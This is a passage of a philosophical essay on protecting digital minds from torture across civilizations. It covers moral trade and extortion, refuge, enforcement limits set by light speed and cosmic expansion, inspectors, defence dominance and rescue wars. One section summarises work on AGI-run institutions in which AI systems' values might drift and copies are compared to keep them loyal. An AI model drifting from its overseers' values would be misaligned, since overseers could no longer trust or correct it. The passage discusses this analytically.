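Ord recognizes the problem and imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they believed made things worse. That may be true of a single careful buyer. But when there are many buyers, each may find it worth paying to free the prisoners it is offered, even though the payment encourages extortion against the other buyers.

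MacAskill and Moorhouse think that threats could undo much of the good that trade might do. In their example, 1 per cent of all resources goes into carrying out threats. If bad things matter as much as good ones, the future loses about 2 percentage points of its value, one for the good not produced and one for the harm. If bad things matter a hundred times as much, the future's value falls from 100 to 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing. They add that people with the right values may be less inclined to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

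Outsiders could announce that they will pay only to end practices that began before a certain date. This removes the incentive to start new ones, provided that the outsiders can verify the date and keep their word. However, makers who expect the announcement will start early, and if someone builds a new prison to test the policy, keeping to it means leaving the prisoners in torment.

Payment in kind seems more promising. Outsiders could offer only a design that does the makers' work painlessly. Makers who run suffering minds to repair machinery would benefit, while an extortionist with no machinery would gain little. This fails if the extortionist can resell the design, or if the makers want the suffering itself.

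MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite Tobias Baumann's proposal of surrogate goals. A possible victim would make itself care about something harmless, such as whether anyone makes a certain kind of useless metal ball, as much as it cares about torture. An extortionist could then threaten to make the balls, and nobody would suffer if the victim refused the demand. This would work only if the extortionist believed the new concern was real and had no reason to prefer the old threat.

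### Where an offer becomes a threat

A rule of paying makers but never extortionists requires a way to tell an offer from a threat. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Nozick began with the idea that a threat makes its recipient worse off than he would be in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes him better off. He then described a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises not to beat him the next day if he performs some task. The promise is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not be beating him at all.

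The prisoners' makers are in the slave owner's position when they ask for money to stop. They are offering to sell something if the baseline is what they have always done, but demanding a ransom if it is what they ought to do. The moral baseline seems right for the prisoners, but people would disagree about how it applies to the disputed programs, where the makers sincerely think they are giving up a harmless activity.

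A third baseline is what the makers would have done if they had never expected anyone to pay. This baseline separates makers who want forecasts from extortionists who want money, whatever either thinks about consciousness. But it depends on the counterfactual that Ord found hard to verify, and motives can be mixed. Makers who would have run a million animals anyway might run two million because they expect a payment for each.

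Existing law does not solve the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most legal systems treat contracts made under duress as a special case and often punish threats of violence, but do not prohibit every threat to destroy what someone else values. They suspect that nobody can decide objectively which threats to prohibit. Outsiders may have to settle for a rough rule, such as paying only once to end a practice that plainly had a purpose besides extracting payment, and never basing the amount on the number of minds.

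### Why each outsider may wait for another to pay

If several civilizations want the prisoners freed, each benefits by its own standards when they are freed, whoever pays. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They all value flourishing civilizations a little, but each cares a thousand times as much about an equal quantity of simulations of himself. Acting alone, each creates simulations of himself. If they all agreed to create flourishing civilizations instead, each would get a million times as much of something he values a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain.

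The prisoners' release could work in the same way. Suppose it costs 5, and twenty civilizations would each give up to 1 for it. Together they value it at 20, but none of them will pay 5 alone. Equal shares would cost each only 0.25. Yet each civilization would rather let the others pay, and if they all reason this way, the prisoners won't be released.

Forethought examines assurance contracts, in which people pay only if enough others sign. A contract that requires every signature fails if one party refuses, perhaps irrationally. A lower threshold gives each party a reason to stay out and hope that enough others will sign. In Forethought's model, such contracts usually fail in populations of thousands or more unless the gains are enormous.

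Twenty civilizations might do better. Suppose the contract takes effect if at least eighteen sign, with each signatory paying 5 ÷ 18, or about 0.28. If nineteen of them each have an independent 90 per cent chance of signing, the twentieth has about a 29 per cent chance of providing the deciding signature. Signing brings it an average benefit of 0.29 for an average payment of about 0.20, so it should sign.

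Forethought also warns that parties who foresee a deal may alter themselves so that they no longer care about the good it would provide. The organizers would then leave them out, and others would pay for what they originally wanted. A civilization might be able to do this without changing its values, by adopting a theory of consciousness on which the prisoners feel nothing and returning to its old theory later.

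Because of these problems, Forethought prefers governments that can tax people to fund what those people vote for, and it considers a world of many independent polities bad for moral public goods. Separate value civilizations would have the same difficulty. Forethought also notes that coordination might make a group easier to threaten with something all its members hate, so a joint fund could attract extortionists.

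### Refuge

Some outsiders might offer homes instead of money, promising hardware, energy and legal protection to any mind that reached them. Minds free to leave would then have somewhere to go. Such a promise coerces nobody, unlike smuggling minds out.

Refuge can still cause a dispute. In 1841 slaves aboard the American ship *Creole* seized it and sailed to Nassau in the British Bahamas, where officials let nearly all of them go free. The United States demanded compensation, and in 1855 an international commission awarded the owners about $110,000. Makers who claimed to own an escaped mind might also demand payment. They would also worry that outsiders could study the mind and learn how to build others like it.

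Letting a digital mind leave may not end anyone's captivity. If the makers send a copy of a prisoner abroad and keep the original running, they add a free mind without reducing the number being tormented. A refuge that wanted to reduce the torment would have to check that the makers had stopped every copy at home, which again requires inspection.

The offer would work best for minds that their makers no longer want. The makers of the contented workers would lose little by sending outdated workers abroad instead of erasing them. The workers might not want to go, since they want to serve their makers, so the outsiders should let them choose between leaving and staying in storage. Running billions of retired workers would be expensive, but the outsiders could run them slowly or a few at a time.

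### Makers who will not sell

Outsiders cannot use trade to influence makers who, unlike Rawls's Aztec-like society, do not need it. Such makers might still value a promise that nobody would attack them, but outsiders who offered it in return for concessions would come close to threatening them.

Even makers who want other things may refuse every payment the outsiders are willing to offer, as they would in the earlier example if they gained 12 from the practice. The two sides might still agree to limit the practice, such as by holding fewer prisoners or shortening sentences. Ord notes that someone will not accept a trade that requires breaking an absolute moral rule. Makers who believed they had a sacred duty to punish the prisoners would not release even one for payment, and some outsiders may believe just as firmly that nobody should pay a torturer.

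Payment could add to the suffering if the makers value the practice above everything else. Suppose they think that punishing wicked minds is the best thing anyone can do, and they agree to release a thousand prisoners in exchange for energy. They could use that energy to create and punish two thousand more. Outsiders would have to pay in something the makers could not turn into punishment, and makers who cared about little else would have little reason to accept it.

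## Enforcing protections across interstellar and intergalactic distances

Makers who refuse every payment might still give way to force, but outsiders have to reach them first. Because nothing travels faster than light, outsiders learn of abuse only after a delay, and their response takes more time to arrive.

Suppose the tormented prisoners are 1,000 light years away. News that the torment has begun takes 1,000 years to arrive, and a rescue fleet takes at least another 1,000. If the prisoners think a million times faster than human beings, by then they have lived through

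2,000 × 1,000,000 = 2,000,000,000 years.

A fleet that managed only half the speed of light would add another billion.

The fleet would also set out without knowing what it would find, since the makers might free the prisoners, create a thousand times as many, or die out while it travelled. Nobody at home could send new orders in time, so the commander would have to decide alone whether there was still anyone to rescue, and whether to fight people whose distant ancestors had set up the prison.

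### What the expansion of space puts out of reach

The expansion of space also limits enforcement between galaxies. Gravity holds our galaxy and its near neighbours together in the Local Group, but the space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal sent from Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Astronomers can see regions that are now up to 46.4 billion light years away, so the part we can affect contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can observe, since (16.5 ÷ 46.4)³ is about 0.045. About three more galaxies move out of reach every year. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia entry, notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away for us ever to see them as they are now.

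Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, no other galaxy group will be reachable from the Local Group, though the Local Group's own galaxies will remain reachable from one another. He cautions that these limits depend on the standard cosmological model. They would need to be recalculated if the expansion of the universe does not keep accelerating.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, asks how much settlers could say to the galaxy they came from. He treats the 16.6 billion light years that light can still cover (his figure differs slightly from Ord's) as a budget, which the settlers' journey and every later message use up. If settlers travel at a fraction v of the speed of light and then exchange n messages with home, one after another, they can be no farther away than

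R = 16.6v ÷ (1 + vn) billion light years.

If a civilization expands at more than about 26 per cent of the speed of light, most of the space it eventually occupies will be too far away to send even one message home. Near the speed of light, that share approaches seven-eighths. Nearer settlements could exchange more messages with us, about 2,770 for those in the closest large galaxy outside the Local Group and about 70 for those in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster.

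The same budget also limits rescue. For a settlement at distance R, the settlers' journey uses R ÷ v, their victims' call for help uses R, and the rescuers' journey uses another R ÷ v if they travel as fast as the settlers. Rescuers can therefore reach only 1 ÷ (2 + v)³ of the space the settlers finally occupy, even if the abuse begins on the day the settlers arrive. That share is one twenty-seventh near the speed of light and never more than one-eighth at lower speeds. Closer civilizations could reach more of the victims, but they might be similar settlements with the same habits.

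### What is left of a duty to rescue

Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Outsiders therefore have no duty to rescue prisoners in a galaxy they can never reach, and a right to do so would be useless.

A rescue from 1,000 light years away is possible, but it would arrive at least 2,000 years after the events that prompted it, because the news and the fleet must each cross that distance. The duty to rescue remains, since even prisoners who have suffered for two billion years would gain from an end to their suffering. But the delay makes the rescue less likely to help anyone. If the practice has a 10 per cent chance of ending without help in each century, the chance that it lasts for twenty centuries is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The cost of the fleet and the danger to bystanders do not fall in proportion to that chance.

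What someone can do also changes over time. A tenant who gambles away the rent cannot pay it when it is due, but we blame him because he could have kept the money. A civilization that sends out settlers knows it will soon be unable to restrain them. If it has a duty to the minds they may create, it must do most of what that duty requires before the ships leave.

This reasoning does not apply to civilizations that evolved separately, because outsiders never had an earlier chance to influence them. Outsiders can still send criticism, or plans for a machine that does the makers' work without suffering. Neither needs a reply, so this help arrives after a single one-way trip rather than a long negotiation.

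### Arrangements made before the settlers leave

The simplest precaution is a treaty in which all the groups of settlers promise, before they separate, not to torture the minds they create. A treaty takes little effort and gives later critics something to cite, as Britain could cite the promises Brazil had broken. But within a few generations the people in charge may feel no more bound by it than modern Italians do by a promise of the Roman Senate, and nobody nearby will have a reason to enforce it.

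The settlers could also post a bond, some valuable property that they would lose if they broke the treaty. How well this deters them depends on where the property is held. Suppose a bank in the home system holds it, 1,000 light years from the settlers. News of a breach would take 1,000 years to reach the bank, and the settlers would not feel the loss until 1,000 years after that, when the property failed to arrive. Someone who values next year's goods 1 per cent less than this year's values a loss 2,000 years away at about two-billionths of the same loss today. Even at a tenth of a per cent, the threat keeps only about 14 per cent of its force. It would have practically no effect on makers who think a million times faster than we do and are equally impatient by their own clocks.

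A bond would be more effective if a court in the settlers' own star system held it. It could be a reserve of fuel and hardware that the settlers want but do not need, and that the court could use to run any minds it freed. This would be better than giving the court one of two keys needed to run the settlers' power stations. Withholding that key would also cut off the imprisoned minds' power, and the settlers would choose whom to switch off first.

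Both the treaty and the bond need someone or something on site to find out what is happening and act on it. This could be a resident inspector, or a safeguard that the founders build into the computers and factories every settlement depends on, so that the machines will not run a program that torments a mind. A built-in safeguard acts at once, while an inspector can use judgement in cases the founders did not foresee. Either must keep serving its purpose for an extremely long time among people who may want to be rid of it.

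### Whether an institution could keep its rules for a million years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that this is feasible. They assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which for them means AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human being. Their argument has three parts:

1. **The rules would survive.** An institution could store many copies and correct each against the others. The chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. It could also store whole minds that understood the founders' intentions, and ask them about new cases.
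2. **The staff would stay loyal.** AI systems might change their values as they learned. For an important decision, the institution could start up an unused copy of the original system, or brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers.
3. **Nobody would overthrow it.** If the institution began with uncontested economic and military power, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop rivals from arming.

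They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They are fairly sure about storage and power, but less sure about loyalty, because they cannot show that they have ruled out every way the systems' values might drift. They think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years unless it met aliens, but they commit only to a probability of at least 20 per cent.

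History gives reasons to doubt that an institution could last a million years. Hitler's Reich was supposed to last a thousand years and lasted twelve. Finnveden and colleagues reply that states have fallen because of foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and revolt, and that a dominant institution run by machines would not be vulnerable to any of these. This is a good reply about the known causes of collapse, but others could arise over a million years. Olson also points out that a plan directed from the home galaxy requires values to stay consistent over cosmic time and distance, while expansion itself does not. Settlers whose goals drift will keep spreading as long as those in each new settlement have some reason to send out the next.

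The assumption about power is the most troubling for a ban on torture. Copying the rules protects them from accidents, but not from people who set out to destroy every copy. The institution enforcing the ban would therefore have to be stronger than anyone else in each settlement, or the settlers would have to keep wanting it there. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such an institution is feasible, and they say that locking in bad values could be a catastrophe.

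### What inspectors would have to see

Outsiders can learn a little about a civilization from a distance. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, estimates that a network of telescopes about a hundred times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun could make out features a kilometre across in the Andromeda galaxy. Computers also give off heat, so outsiders could estimate how much energy a civilization was using, but they could not tell whether it was using that energy to forecast the weather or to torment captive minds.

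An inspector on the spot would need

- a list of all the hardware able to run minds, which it could check against the settlement's total power use and waste heat,
- the programs actually running on that hardware, including the keys to any encrypted ones,
- records of when the makers start, copy, alter and erase minds,
- the power to arrive unannounced, so that the makers could not pause the torment during visits, and
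- private conversations with the minds, in which the makers could neither listen nor edit the answers.

With all this, the inspector would know what the programs do, but not whether they feel anything while doing it. As with the right of search at sea, the inspector would need either the makers' permission or enough force to inspect without it.

Makers have respectable reasons to refuse inspection. If their own citizens are digital, searching every computer means searching every citizen's thoughts, which few people would accept even if they let customs officers open their suitcases. Inspectors could also steal valuable designs. And in a dangerous universe, attackers could use the list of hardware to find targets. Millidge thinks a civilization's best protection is to keep its settlements moving unpredictably, and a list that helped attackers find them would weaken that protection.

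Bostrom and Shulman's forgetful inspector, which reports only whether a crime is taking place, meets most of these objections. It could keep the list of hardware inside the settlement and send outsiders a single word. Starting each search with a fresh copy, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest for other purposes, would also make it harder for the makers to win the inspector over during centuries of living together. The makers must still trust that the code they admit matches the inspector's published code, and the inspector must still trust that the machines it sees are real and not a simulation the makers have prepared.

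At 1,000 light years, the single word would also arrive too late to help much. A resident inspector protects the prisoners only if it can act on its own, such as by releasing the bond, calling on a local court or stopping the program. Settlers would probably agree more readily to give an inspector these powers before they left, while they still wanted ships and fuel from the people asking for the agreement.

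### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

If these precautions fail or nobody took them, a rescue fleet still has to win when it arrives. MacAskill's suggestion that solar systems may be defence dominant has had some discussion since 2025, mostly in essays and on websites rather than in scientific journals.

Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, imagines a war between two equally advanced civilizations that occupy neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. He considers three weapons:

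- **Lasers** give no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. But the attackers would be aiming at positions five million years out of date, so they could hit stars and planets but not settlements that kept changing course.
- **Projectiles** at nine-tenths of the speed of light could steer towards moving targets. The defenders might have more than 250,000 years' warning, though, and would only need to push each projectile slightly off course.
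- **Invasion ships** have to slow down, which takes thousands of years and is visible from far away. They would then face an enemy with all its industry close at hand.

He concludes that prepared defenders have a strong advantage in conflicts between galaxies. He thinks the two sides are "much more finely balanced" in conflicts between neighbouring solar systems, with defence still slightly ahead. He makes exceptions for defenders who are unprepared and for attackers whose ideology makes them indifferent to their own losses. A civilization on a moral crusade might well be such an attacker.

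An anonymous physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections to the claim that space warfare favours defenders, but concludes that the claim probably survives. One of the most serious objections is that laser beams spread. The radius of the spot is about 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the laser array. For infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, an array 1,000 kilometres wide would produce a spot about 29 million kilometres in radius at the distance of Andromeda, and the beam would be far too weak to destroy anything. This correction helps defenders in other galaxies much more than those in nearby systems. At 1,000 light years, the same array would produce a spot about 11,500 kilometres in radius, less than twice the radius of the Earth.

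Planets would then be easy targets, unlike moving settlements. If attackers aimed using light that left a free-floating settlement just before it changed its speed by one metre per second, the settlement would be about 63 million kilometres from its expected position when their beam arrived 2,000 years later.

The critique also says that deflecting a projectile of a billion kilograms takes about 10²⁰ joules, which is much more than a nudge. But accelerating that projectile to nine-tenths of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the defenders would still need only about a millionth as much energy as the attackers.

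Real opponents would usually be unequal, whereas Millidge assumes two equal sides. This is the most important objection for rescue, because a much older and richer civilization might overwhelm the minds' makers if they had only just settled their first few systems.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, defended the opposite view in an older piece about wars in space. He compares them with nuclear war, in which a defender can do little except dig deep shelters, and thinks attacks from space would be so destructive and so hard to see coming that striking first would be an advantage. He is writing about populations on planets, which Millidge agrees are extremely vulnerable. The two disagree less than they seem, because Millidge's defenders survive by leaving their planets, though nobody knows whether a real civilization would be willing to do that.

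None of these estimates has been tested, and they all leave out weapons that nobody has thought of. They are decent evidence that distance favours defenders and that this advantage is smaller between neighbouring stars, but poor evidence about who would win at 1,000 light years.

Even where attackers have the advantage, rescuers face a further problem, because lasers and projectiles would destroy the hardware the prisoners live in. The prisoners beg for the torment to end, but that doesn't mean they are asking to die. To free them, the rescuers must land, capture the computers intact and hold them, which requires the invasion ships that Millidge considers the least promising weapon. Breaking in remotely may be no easier, because he also expects defenders to win in computer warfare, where cryptography favours them.

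Wiblin, who presented Millidge's argument on behalf of the careers organization 80,000 Hours in 2026, expects a stable patchwork of civilizations. He adds that an attacker who wanted to stop a practice might be able to do so with far fewer resources by negotiating or trading. That is probably right where the makers want something, though one offer and its reply would take 2,000 years in the example.

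### Binding settlers in advance

If late rescues usually fail, the best chance to protect created minds comes before the settlers leave. But rules that hold for a million years would impose one generation's morality on all later ones. If the citizens of ancient Athens had set such rules, they would probably have included slavery. MacAskill thinks we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, and warns that "committing today to some particular vision would be a great mistake."

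The usual reply is that a ban on torture leaves settlers free to choose their religion, government, art and nearly every kind of mind they might create, so it does not impose a vision of the future. It also takes away nothing they had a right to, since on Altman and Wellman's theory even a self-governing people such as the heirs has no right to torture. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to stop worse values from becoming permanent. Without any rule, the first settlers to build a secure prison could make their own morality last as long as the ban would have.

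This reply is convincing about the ban but less so about the means of enforcing it. A guardian that can search every computer and stop any program could enforce a state religion as easily as a ban on torture, and the settlers would have only its founders' promise that it never would. The founders could reduce the danger by building a guardian that can halt programs but cannot punish anyone, change any mind or give any other order. However, a guardian with a mistaken idea of torture could still halt many harmless programs.

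Whoever words the ban also has to decide what counts as a mind and what counts as torture. A guardian that applied its founders' theory of consciousness forever might ignore real victims in the disputed programs or shut down harmless forecasts. It would also need to let minds choose pain, as athletes and penitents do, while rejecting consent that their makers had designed into them. The ban would not help the contented workers, because they are not in pain. Anyone who thinks their treatment is wrong would want a broader rule, which would be harder to defend.

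The founders could therefore permanently ban only the clearest case, severe suffering that a mind is trying to escape, and leave the theory of consciousness to local courts that can revise it. The makers of minds might try to gain control of the courts, but this is a smaller risk than having a permanent guardian enforce a mistake forever. If the narrow ban proved wrong, the settlers would have lost some experiences that hardly anyone would choose, whereas omitting a ban that was needed could leave victims suffering for billions of years.

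MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. Neighbouring settlers could adopt the ban for 10,000 years and then meet to reconsider it. Settlers in galaxies that had drifted out of one another's reach could not meet when their agreement expired. Each group would have to decide alone whether to renew it, and the minds that group had created might have no say.

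## How doctrines of rescue could cause wars between civilizations

Civilizations that never agreed on a ban, or let one lapse, would each have to decide when to go to war over mistreated minds. If they all adopted the same seemingly modest rule, permitting war to protect minds from grave harm, it could lead to a great many wars.

### The symmetry argument

1. The rule permits any civilization to go to war to protect minds from grave harm.
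2. No court stands above the civilizations, so each applies the rule using its own beliefs about which things are minds and what harms them.
3. Civilizations with different values and theories of consciousness will sincerely disagree about both.
4. So many of them will conclude that they may attack a neighbour who, in the neighbour's own opinion, has done nothing wrong.
5. The neighbour will regard the attack as aggression and fight back, and may have accusations of its own.

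If each of 20 civilizations could accuse any of the other 19, there would be 20 × 19 = 380 possible accusations. If each accusation had a 5 per cent chance of seeming justified to the accuser, a doctrine of rescue would create about 19 causes for war.

Even if the rule permits war only when minds really are being harmed, it doesn't prevent a war based on a mistaken accusation, because the mistaken side can't tell that it is mistaken. A defender of the rule could still reasonably say that mistaken accusers have no right to attack. The sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria similarly held that only one side in a war can really be in the right, though the other may be innocent because it is honestly mistaken.

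In a 1966 essay, the Australian international relations theorist Hedley Bull contrasted a society of states that agree well enough to enforce a common law with one whose members agree only on rules for living side by side. He worried that if states in the second kind of society claimed a right to enforce justice, they might weaken the rules that keep the peace without achieving justice. Value civilizations would probably have even less in common than the states Bull was writing about.

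Europe's wars of religion are the obvious precedent. The Protestant tract *Vindiciae contra tyrannos* (1579) argued that princes should help their neighbours' subjects when a ruler persecuted them for the true faith, and Catholics made similar arguments for invading Protestant England. Religion was never the only motive, and Catholic France paid for a Protestant Swedish army in the Thirty Years War. But the belief that rulers were endangering souls gave both sides a cause that was hard to abandon. The peace of 1648 limited rulers' power over religion. In much of Germany it protected forms of worship people had practised in 1624, and it made France and Sweden guarantors of the settlement. Both sides had agreed to these minimum protections in writing, so neither had to rely on the other's theology.

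### Three Worlds Collide

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella written partly to illustrate points about the nature of morality, puts humans on both sides of the symmetry argument. The crew of a research ship meet aliens who have about a hundred children each and eat nearly all of them. The children can talk, and they scream and run away. The aliens' word for "good" means "to eat children", and the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, traces the custom to a time when the species couldn't feed all its young and treated parents who spared their own as traitors.

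Some of the crew want to fetch an army and rescue the children. Others ask what the rescuers will do when the children grow up and want to eat their own children. The rescuers could exterminate the species, guard it forever or alter it, but nobody likes any of these plans.

Then a third species arrives, far stronger than the other two. It has abolished its own pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, and cannot bear that humans still feel them. The captain objects that humans have chosen this. The aliens reply that human children have not, and that a child in pain only wants it to stop. The crew had just made much the same argument about the children of the other alien species.

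The strong aliens propose that all three species change. The child-eaters would eat their young before the young became conscious, and humans would give up pain. In return, the strong aliens would learn humour and begin eating some of their own young, also before they became conscious. The captain admits that this is more than the humans had thought of offering the child-eaters. In one ending, humanity accepts. In the other, the crew blow up a star in human space to cut the aliens off, killing most of the fifteen billion people who live there.

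One reader who commented on *Super Happy People*, the chapter in which the strong aliens appear, opposed war against the child-eaters, asking how he would want a stronger species with different values to deal with humans. Another reader doubted that the two cases were alike, because humans might see the strong aliens' way of life as a better version of human life, while human values had no such appeal for the child-eaters.

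A more important difference is that the eaten children suffer for about a month as they are digested, which is far worse than a broken finger. A rule limited to extreme suffering would permit the first rescue and forbid the second. But the limit prevents war only if the parties roughly agree on what counts as extreme, and the strong aliens, who feel other people's pain as their own, might consider a broken finger extreme.

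### The proportionality sum

The calculation that seemed to favour a raid to free the simulated animals can also make a far larger war look proportionate. Suppose a war would kill a trillion people, and the attackers think there is a 1 per cent chance that a quadrillion minds inside the other civilization are in torment. The expected number of victims is then ten trillion, or ten for each person the war would kill. Even with a one in five chance of success, the war would free two trillion victims in expectation, so it would still look proportionate.

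The other civilization can make the same calculation about a quadrillion programs that its accusers run. Each side then has grounds to attack the other. If each suspicion has a 1 per cent chance of being right, independently of the other, the chance that neither side has any victims to rescue is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent.

People made calculations of this kind long before anyone imagined digital minds. At the Valladolid debate of 1550 and 1551, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended the Spanish conquest of Mexico partly by claiming that the Aztecs had sacrificed more than 20,000 people a year, so ending the practice had saved far more people than the conquest killed. Bartolomé de las Casas replied that the number was below fifty.

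One way to prevent high enough stakes from justifying any war is to cap the killing, for example by forbidding any war likely to kill more than a billion people. The cap would have to count everyone whom the defenders recognize as a citizen. Otherwise, attackers who believed that digital citizens feel nothing could destroy a whole digital civilization and report no deaths. Even then, a thousand separate wars could each stay below the cap but together kill far more people than it allows. The cap would also protect any abuser who sheltered behind enough citizens, however certain the abuse was.

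Attackers could instead ignore small probabilities, say any credence below 10 per cent. This would block the sum above, but it would restrain only civilizations that have doubts, because a fanatical civilization that was certain of its theory would pass any threshold.

Rescuers should also count the effect of the precedent they set. If their war raised by 2 percentage points the chance of a later war that killed 500 trillion people, it would add another ten trillion expected deaths, as many as the victims they hoped to free. These figures are invented, but an estimate that ignores the precedent could greatly understate the war's expected harm.

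Requiring other civilizations to authorize a war deals better with fanatics. Suppose a war needs the approval of five out of nine civilizations with different values, and a mistaken accusation has a 10 per cent chance of persuading each of them. If they judge independently, fewer than one mistaken accusation in a thousand will get five votes. Real judges would share some prejudices, so more mistaken accusations would pass, and shared interests might lead them to reject correct accusations too. A civilization that believed a quadrillion minds were suffering would also need a reason to accept losing the vote, such as the belief that a universe in which everyone acted alone would be worse by its own values.

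### Why rational parties might fight

Both sides usually lose something by fighting, so a cause for war is not enough to explain why one happens. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders don't agree on terms close to what they expect a war to produce. Suppose the dispute is over something worth 100 to each side, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the attacker and 40 − 10 = 30 to the defender. Any division that gave the attacker between 50 and 70 would be better for both than war. In a dispute over prisoners, for example, the makers might free three-fifths of them.

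Fearon explains war partly by the fact that each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has a reason to exaggerate them. Makers could show outsiders their defences to prove that an attack would fail, but this might also show outsiders how to defeat those defences. Outsiders could say that they would accept a trillion deaths to free the prisoners, but outsiders who were bluffing could say the same. Distance would also leave each side with out-of-date information about the other.

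Rational parties may also fight because they can't commit to a bargain that both prefer to war. The makers might free the prisoners and then secretly run copies of them. The rescuers might promise to ask for nothing more, then make demands about the contented workers once the makers had opened their computers and given up their weapons. This is probably the most serious cause of war here, because digital minds are easy to copy and rescuers who believe they are fighting evil may see no reason to stop at the first concession.

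Commitment is especially difficult when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the attacker's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 20 per cent over the next century. War would then be worth 80 − 10 = 70 to its rival, so the attacker could get at most 30 from a later bargain, compared with 50 from fighting now. The rival might promise the attacker 50 forever, but would have no reason to keep that promise once the rival was strong. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states that fear a rival will develop advanced AI first.

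A digital civilization that doubled its hardware every ten years would have 1,024 times as much after a century, and perhaps 1,024 times as many prisoners. Rescuers would therefore have a military and a moral reason to strike early, possibly before the rival had harmed anyone. Distance weakens this incentive, since it generally favours defenders and gives the rival time to grow while the fleet travels. The danger is greatest between neighbouring stars and in the early years of settlement.

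Wars may also start over something that can't be divided, such as a holy site. Fearon thought this was rarely a good explanation, because the parties can usually trade other things or even draw lots. The prisoners are easy to divide, since their makers can release any number of them, but outsiders may refuse on principle to sign a treaty that leaves two-fifths of them in torment. If the outsiders have a 40 per cent chance of losing the war, they would risk the freedom of all the prisoners to avoid accepting the captivity of some.

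*The Causes of War*, a university lecture, includes the expense of keeping peace among the causes of war. If two hostile civilizations would have to keep fleets ready for a million years, one war might seem cheaper.

### Created minds as hostages

If rescuers care about created minds, the makers can threaten such minds to deter a rescue. Makers who saw a fleet coming could announce that they would torment a trillion more minds if it came any closer. They would need little preparation, because they could copy the minds when they needed them. At a millionfold speed-up, the minds would experience about 114 years in each hour of outside time, so the makers could carry out much of the threat while the rescuers were still landing.

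Some civilizations might hold suffering minds purely as a deterrent, as states keep nuclear weapons. A civilization that had never mistreated anyone might do this because it feared a neighbour's doctrine of rescue. Refusing to give in to extortion would not help, because this civilization would want only to be left alone.

People with no wish to hurt anyone also think of using hostages. A reader commenting on *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter in which the strong aliens make their proposal, suggested that the humans threaten to blow up the star through which those aliens must travel to reach the child-eaters. This would force the strong aliens to save the children and leave humanity alone. The threat would work only if the strong aliens cared about the children, whom the humans would be using as hostages.

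Makers who carried out a threat to harm the minds they had created would be to blame, but rescuers would still have to count that harm when deciding whether to attack. If rescuers always gave way to such threats, every abuser would have an easy defence. Rescuers could avoid the threat by seizing the computers before anyone had time to react, but this requires a surprise attack, and civilizations that expected surprise attacks would have more reason to strike first.

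### A simulated war over virtual hells

Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010) imagines a less destructive way to fight over such minds. Some civilizations preserve their dead as digital minds, and some of those civilizations punish them in virtual hells. The Independent's *Surface Detail, By Iain M Banks* explains that supporters and opponents of the hells fight a virtual war over whether the hells may exist. The opponents include the Culture, a rich and liberal society that officially leaves weaker civilizations alone but has an extreme wing that regularly ignores this policy. Banks himself did not strictly believe in non-intervention. Norman's *The Culture of 'The Culture'* cites a friend's statement that Banks opposed every war Britain fought in his lifetime except NATO's war over Kosovo.

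Nexon (2012), in *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata*, notes that people have sometimes called the use of force to settle a political dispute an "appeal to heaven". In Fearon's terms, a simulated war is a sensible way to make that appeal because it can give each side about the same chance of winning as a real war, without the destruction.

But the loser has to accept the result. In the novel, the opponents of the hells are losing, so they try to cheat and then take the war into physical space. Suppose the stakes are again worth 100, and the losing side would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a real war but would lose 10 by fighting it. Fighting would be worth 30 to them and accepting defeat nothing, so they would gain by breaking the agreement unless somebody could punish them for it. A safer agreement would leave the loser with something worth more than 30, for example by letting the winners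 keep the hells but strictly limiting the sentences.

The opponents of the hells may have been right to break the agreement. They had promised to let the torture continue if they lost, but many philosophers think a promise to go along with a serious wrong is not binding. The minds in the hells had also never agreed to let a simulated war decide their fate. However, if opponents of torture were known to break such agreements whenever they lost, nobody would agree to fight a simulated war with them, and they would have to choose between a real war and doing nothing.

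The simulated soldiers matter too. One officer in the novel dies and returns countless times. Nexon quotes a passage from Banks's later novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* arguing that switching off a simulation full of living, thinking creatures amounts to genocide. If the simulated soldiers were conscious and did not survive the game, the war could kill as many people as a real one. Civilizations could avoid this by using programs that feel nothing, if they agreed which programs those were.

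### The price of strict non-intervention

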